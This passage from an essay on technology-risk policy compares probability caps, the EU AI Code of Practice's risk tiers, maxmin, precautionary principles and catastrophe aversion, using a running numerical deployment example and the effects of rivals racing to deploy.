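Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's dangers at the same rate no matter how few sectors use it. If people can discover those dangers only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman leave this possibility, and the experiments it might justify, to future work.

Suppose only a small trial of the example technology could reveal whether the design's safety level is 0.99 or 0.81. Counting the losses of both exposed parties, at 0.99 the design is worth 99 − 20 − 10 = +69, so the information is worth half that, or 34.5. The trial is worth running if its own chance of causing the catastrophe is below about 1.7%.

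Such a trial has to reveal how the technology might fail, because surviving it would be only weak evidence of safety. If the two designs were equally likely beforehand, one full deployment without a catastrophe would raise the chance of having the better design only from 50% to 55%. Early trials are therefore most useful when small failures give warning of large ones and the people running the trials can stop them.

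### A limit on the probability of disaster

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a maximum acceptable probability of harm. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992), Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It based these limits on risks people already ran in the more dangerous ordinary jobs and on the roads. It regarded a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the tolerable and broadly acceptable levels, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, so a form of cost-benefit analysis still applies.

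The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also started from everyday dangers. In its 1986 safety goals, it said that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Engineers cannot measure an increase that small, so the commission uses a simpler benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 reactor-years. Five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 4,000. Counting the three at Fukushima as a single accident gives about one in 6,700.

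Aviation regulators derived their limit from accident records. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them, giving each a limit of about one in a billion per hour. No manufacturer can test a part for a billion hours, so engineers calculate most of these probabilities. A manufacturer can also misclassify a failure before anyone calculates its probability. Boeing did not class a malfunction of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system as catastrophic, so the strictest limit did not apply to it. Two crashes involving that system killed 346 people.

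A cap of 1% would rule out the example technology until its safety level reached 0.99. By the earlier timetable, a party with no rivals would want to wait about that long anyway, so it would lose almost nothing under the cap. The cap does more harm if safety stops improving. It would permanently forbid a technology stuck at 0.97, even though that technology would be worth +27 to the two exposed parties together, and it would still forbid it if the prize were 10,000.

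Critics of caps usually object that they ignore benefits. Defenders can answer that a cap avoids the two inputs that are easiest to manipulate, the size of the benefit and the monetary value assigned to a catastrophe, and that a regulator can set it before anyone has invested in a particular project. But a cap still requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which for a new technology may be little better than a guess. A cap on each project also doesn't limit the total risk. Twenty deployments, each with an independent 1% risk, would together carry about an 18% chance of catastrophe.

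### The EU's code for AI developers

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on systemic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Each developer must write and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the code sets no maximum probability for these risks.

For every major risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It then assesses the model against these tiers with a safety margin that must allow for testing errors and for people getting around the safeguards. The developer may proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. It must also send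 the EU's AI Office a report that explains its decision and states the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

The developer has to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so two companies could give the same answer while tolerating very different risks. In the running example, a firm with assets of 50 breaks even at a safety level of 0.4, while the two exposed parties together need 0.957. The code requires the firm to explain its choice but doesn't specify which level between those two to use as the threshold.

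This approach can reasonably be defended because a regulator can check whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but nobody can check a claim that the risk of catastrophe is below one in a million. A numerical cap might only encourage developers to produce numbers that fit under it. As evidence improves, the AI Office can also demand stricter criteria than a developer would choose.

The current version of the code is still the one published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not a signatory. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties the code explains also apply to companies that haven't signed. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins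 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. Later that month it sent developers its first formal requests for information, some about safety, security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Planning for the worst plausible odds

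If experts cannot agree on a probability, a decision-maker can work with a range. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the best-known rule for this in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker lists the probability distributions it takes seriously, calculates each option's expected value under each distribution, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

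The maxmin rule fits a common attitude to unclear odds. Suppose one bag holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the first bag, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second bag can explain this, because if they thought red was less likely than black there, they should prefer that bag when betting on black. The French underwriters in Gollier's account showed a milder form of this attitude. Under the maxmin rule, they would have charged about 50% more for the unclear risk than for the known one, but they charged only about a third more.

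Suppose the plausible safety levels for the example technology run from 0.85 to 0.97. The expected value of deploying is −75 at the bottom of the range and +57 at the top. Not deploying is worth zero at every level, so maxmin rules out deployment. Deployment would pass only if the lowest plausible safety level were above 0.918.

A single pessimistic estimate can therefore determine the result. If the range had to include every published estimate of the danger from AI, the lowest safety level would be about 0.05 and almost nothing would pass. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule doesn't require this, because the range includes only the distributions the decision-maker considers relevant, but it doesn't specify how to choose them.

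A common compromise is to take a weighted average of the worst and best cases. In the example, deployment passes if the worst case gets less than about 43% of the weight. The most pessimistic estimate then no longer decides the outcome alone, but people can dispute what the weight should be. Maxmin is easiest to defend when evidence has narrowed the range and the experts still at its lower end can explain how the disaster would happen.

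### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Few people object to the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions prohibit a potentially harmful activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The opposite approach is "permissionless innovation", which *Radical Optionality* (by Winter and Bullock) attributes to writers such as Adam Thierer. Under this approach, the state enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards.

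A strong precautionary rule would forbid the example technology at 0.9, and probably at 0.99. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule, applied consistently, forbids everything, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and delaying a medicine may kill people it would have saved. He thought the rule seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

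Sunstein proposed keeping a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators would pay special attention to the worst case but also consider what they would lose by avoiding it. In the example, refusing the technology gives up at most 90, while a catastrophe would cost the two parties 2,000, so the case for refusal is good. That case would be much weaker if the technology might also prevent a disaster of similar size.

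In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and four co-authors defended a stricter rule for fewer cases. They limited it to "ruin", meaning harm that is irreversible and could spread through a whole system. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails in such cases, they argued, because a society that keeps taking small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined. Taking a 1 in 1,000 risk 1,000 times leaves a 37% chance of survival. They therefore wanted supporters of a technology that risks ruin to bear the burden of proof, whatever its benefits.

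This version answers part of Sunstein's criticism. Crossing a road is dangerous, but one pedestrian's death does not endanger everyone else, so the principle does not apply. Taleb and his co-authors would also leave nuclear power to ordinary risk management, because a reactor accident does local damage. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which could spread across the world.

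Taleb and his co-authors did not accept the reassurance Weitzman drew from evolution, because nature tests genetic variations slowly and locally. Their disagreement shows how much depends on which technologies threaten ruin, and the principle provides no way to decide that. Sunstein's objection also still applies when refusing a technology carries its own risk of ruin. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of stagnation, a thousand years of refusal would be just as dangerous.

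In the EU's code, Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. They conclude that developers should consider where current trends are heading when identifying risks. This gives developers more dangers to examine but doesn't require them to prove that a model is safe.

### Are 1,000 deaths together worse than 1,000 apart?

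The alternatives so far deal with uncertainty and delay, but a planner might also object to how an NPV adds up deaths. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 1% risk of dying. About 10 will die, and more than 25 deaths would be very unlikely. If a single event instead has a 1% chance of killing all 1,000, the average is still 10 deaths, but the possible loss is far greater. An ordinary NPV is the same in both cases if it values each death equally, but a planner with catastrophe aversion prefers the first.

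Some safety rules include this preference. Dutch guidance for hazardous plants has set a limit on the yearly probability of accidents: 1 in 100,000 for those that kill at least ten people and 1 in 10 million for those that kill at least 100. The allowed probability therefore falls by a factor of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of ten.

Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose two people face a total risk of one expected death. If one person is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies. It seems fairer to give each an independent 50% risk, but then there is a 25% chance that both die. When individual risks are independent, making them more equal while keeping their total the same makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

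In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018), Carole Bernard, Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich extended the analysis to interdependent risks, which describe real catastrophes better than independent ones do. They worked out when more equal or more closely linked risks make an outcome more catastrophic.

| How chance decides | Risk to each person | Chance that both die |
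|---|---|---|
| One person is certain to die | 100% and 0% | 0% |
| A separate coin for each person | 50% and 50% | 25% |
| One coin decides which of them dies | 50% and 50% | 0% |
| One coin decides whether both die | 50% and 50% | 50% |

The last three arrangements are equally fair beforehand, but they differ greatly in how likely two people are to die. The example technology resembles the last one, since its two exposed parties are either both harmed or both unharmed.

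A planner could include catastrophe aversion by counting a shared loss at, say, 1.5 times its normal value. This would raise the break-even safety level for the two parties together from 0.957 to 0.971. At a safety level of 0.96, the value of deployment would fall from +6 to −34.

Such a planner might accept more deaths in total. If it gives deaths that occur together a weight of 1.5, it would rather let 1,400 people die separately than 1,000 together, although each victim loses just as much either way. It is also unclear whether the public shares this preference. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), 78% of people preferred a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to the certainty of 400. When the same choice was described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain option, so the answers may depend more on wording than on any settled view of catastrophe.

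A better defence of catastrophe aversion is that a disaster does harm beyond the individual deaths. It can destroy a community's ability to care for survivors, and extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. An analyst can add those losses to D directly, which is easier to check than a general multiplier and avoids treating a crash that kills 300 people as a small version of human extinction.

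### What the rules do about rivals

The table applies each rule to one party in the example, first with no rival and then with a rival that will certainly deploy if the party does not. The maxmin row uses safety levels from 0.85 to 0.97 for both systems.

| Rule | No rival | Rival certain to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NPV | Hold back: −20 against 0 | Deploy: −20 against −100 |
| Option value | Wait for more safety | Deploy, because waiting gives the rival the lead |
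| Maxmin | Hold back: −75 against 0 | Deploy: −75 against −150 |
| Shared loss counted at 1.5 times | Hold back: −70 against 0 | Deploy: −70 against −150 |
| Strong precautionary principle | Hold back | No clear answer, since both choices risk ruin |
| Cap of 1% | Hold back | Hold back, and bear the rival's risk |

Option value, maxmin and catastrophe aversion can all correct a careless valuation, and may stop a planner who has ignored the benefits of waiting or trusted one expert too much. But a heavier weight on the catastrophe applies whether the party or its rival causes it, so in Tan's model it cancels out just as D does. In the last two rows in which the party deploys, the advantage of leading is 80 or close to it, as it is under the ordinary NPV.

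Maxmin can even start a race to deploy. Suppose two rivals decide at the same time, and neither has any idea whether the other will deploy. At a safety level of 0.9, the worst result of waiting is −100 and the worst result of deploying is −65. If both follow maxmin, both will deploy, although each would have been better off if both had waited.

A cap restricts what a party may do, regardless of how that party values the result. If it binds everyone, neither side has to fear that the other will deploy first, but if it binds only one side, that side gives up the prize and may still suffer the catastrophe. The taxes in Acemoglu and Lensman have the same strength and weakness, since they change behaviour only where a government can collect them.

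Competition can weaken a cap through developers' own safety policies. Some of these policies have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let developers respond when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office also set strict requirements for evidence and procedure. These limits make it harder for a developer to use a rival's recklessness as an excuse. The EU can enforce them on any company that wants to sell a model in Europe, including American and Chinese ones, but its AI law does not cover systems that a government develops solely for military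 use.
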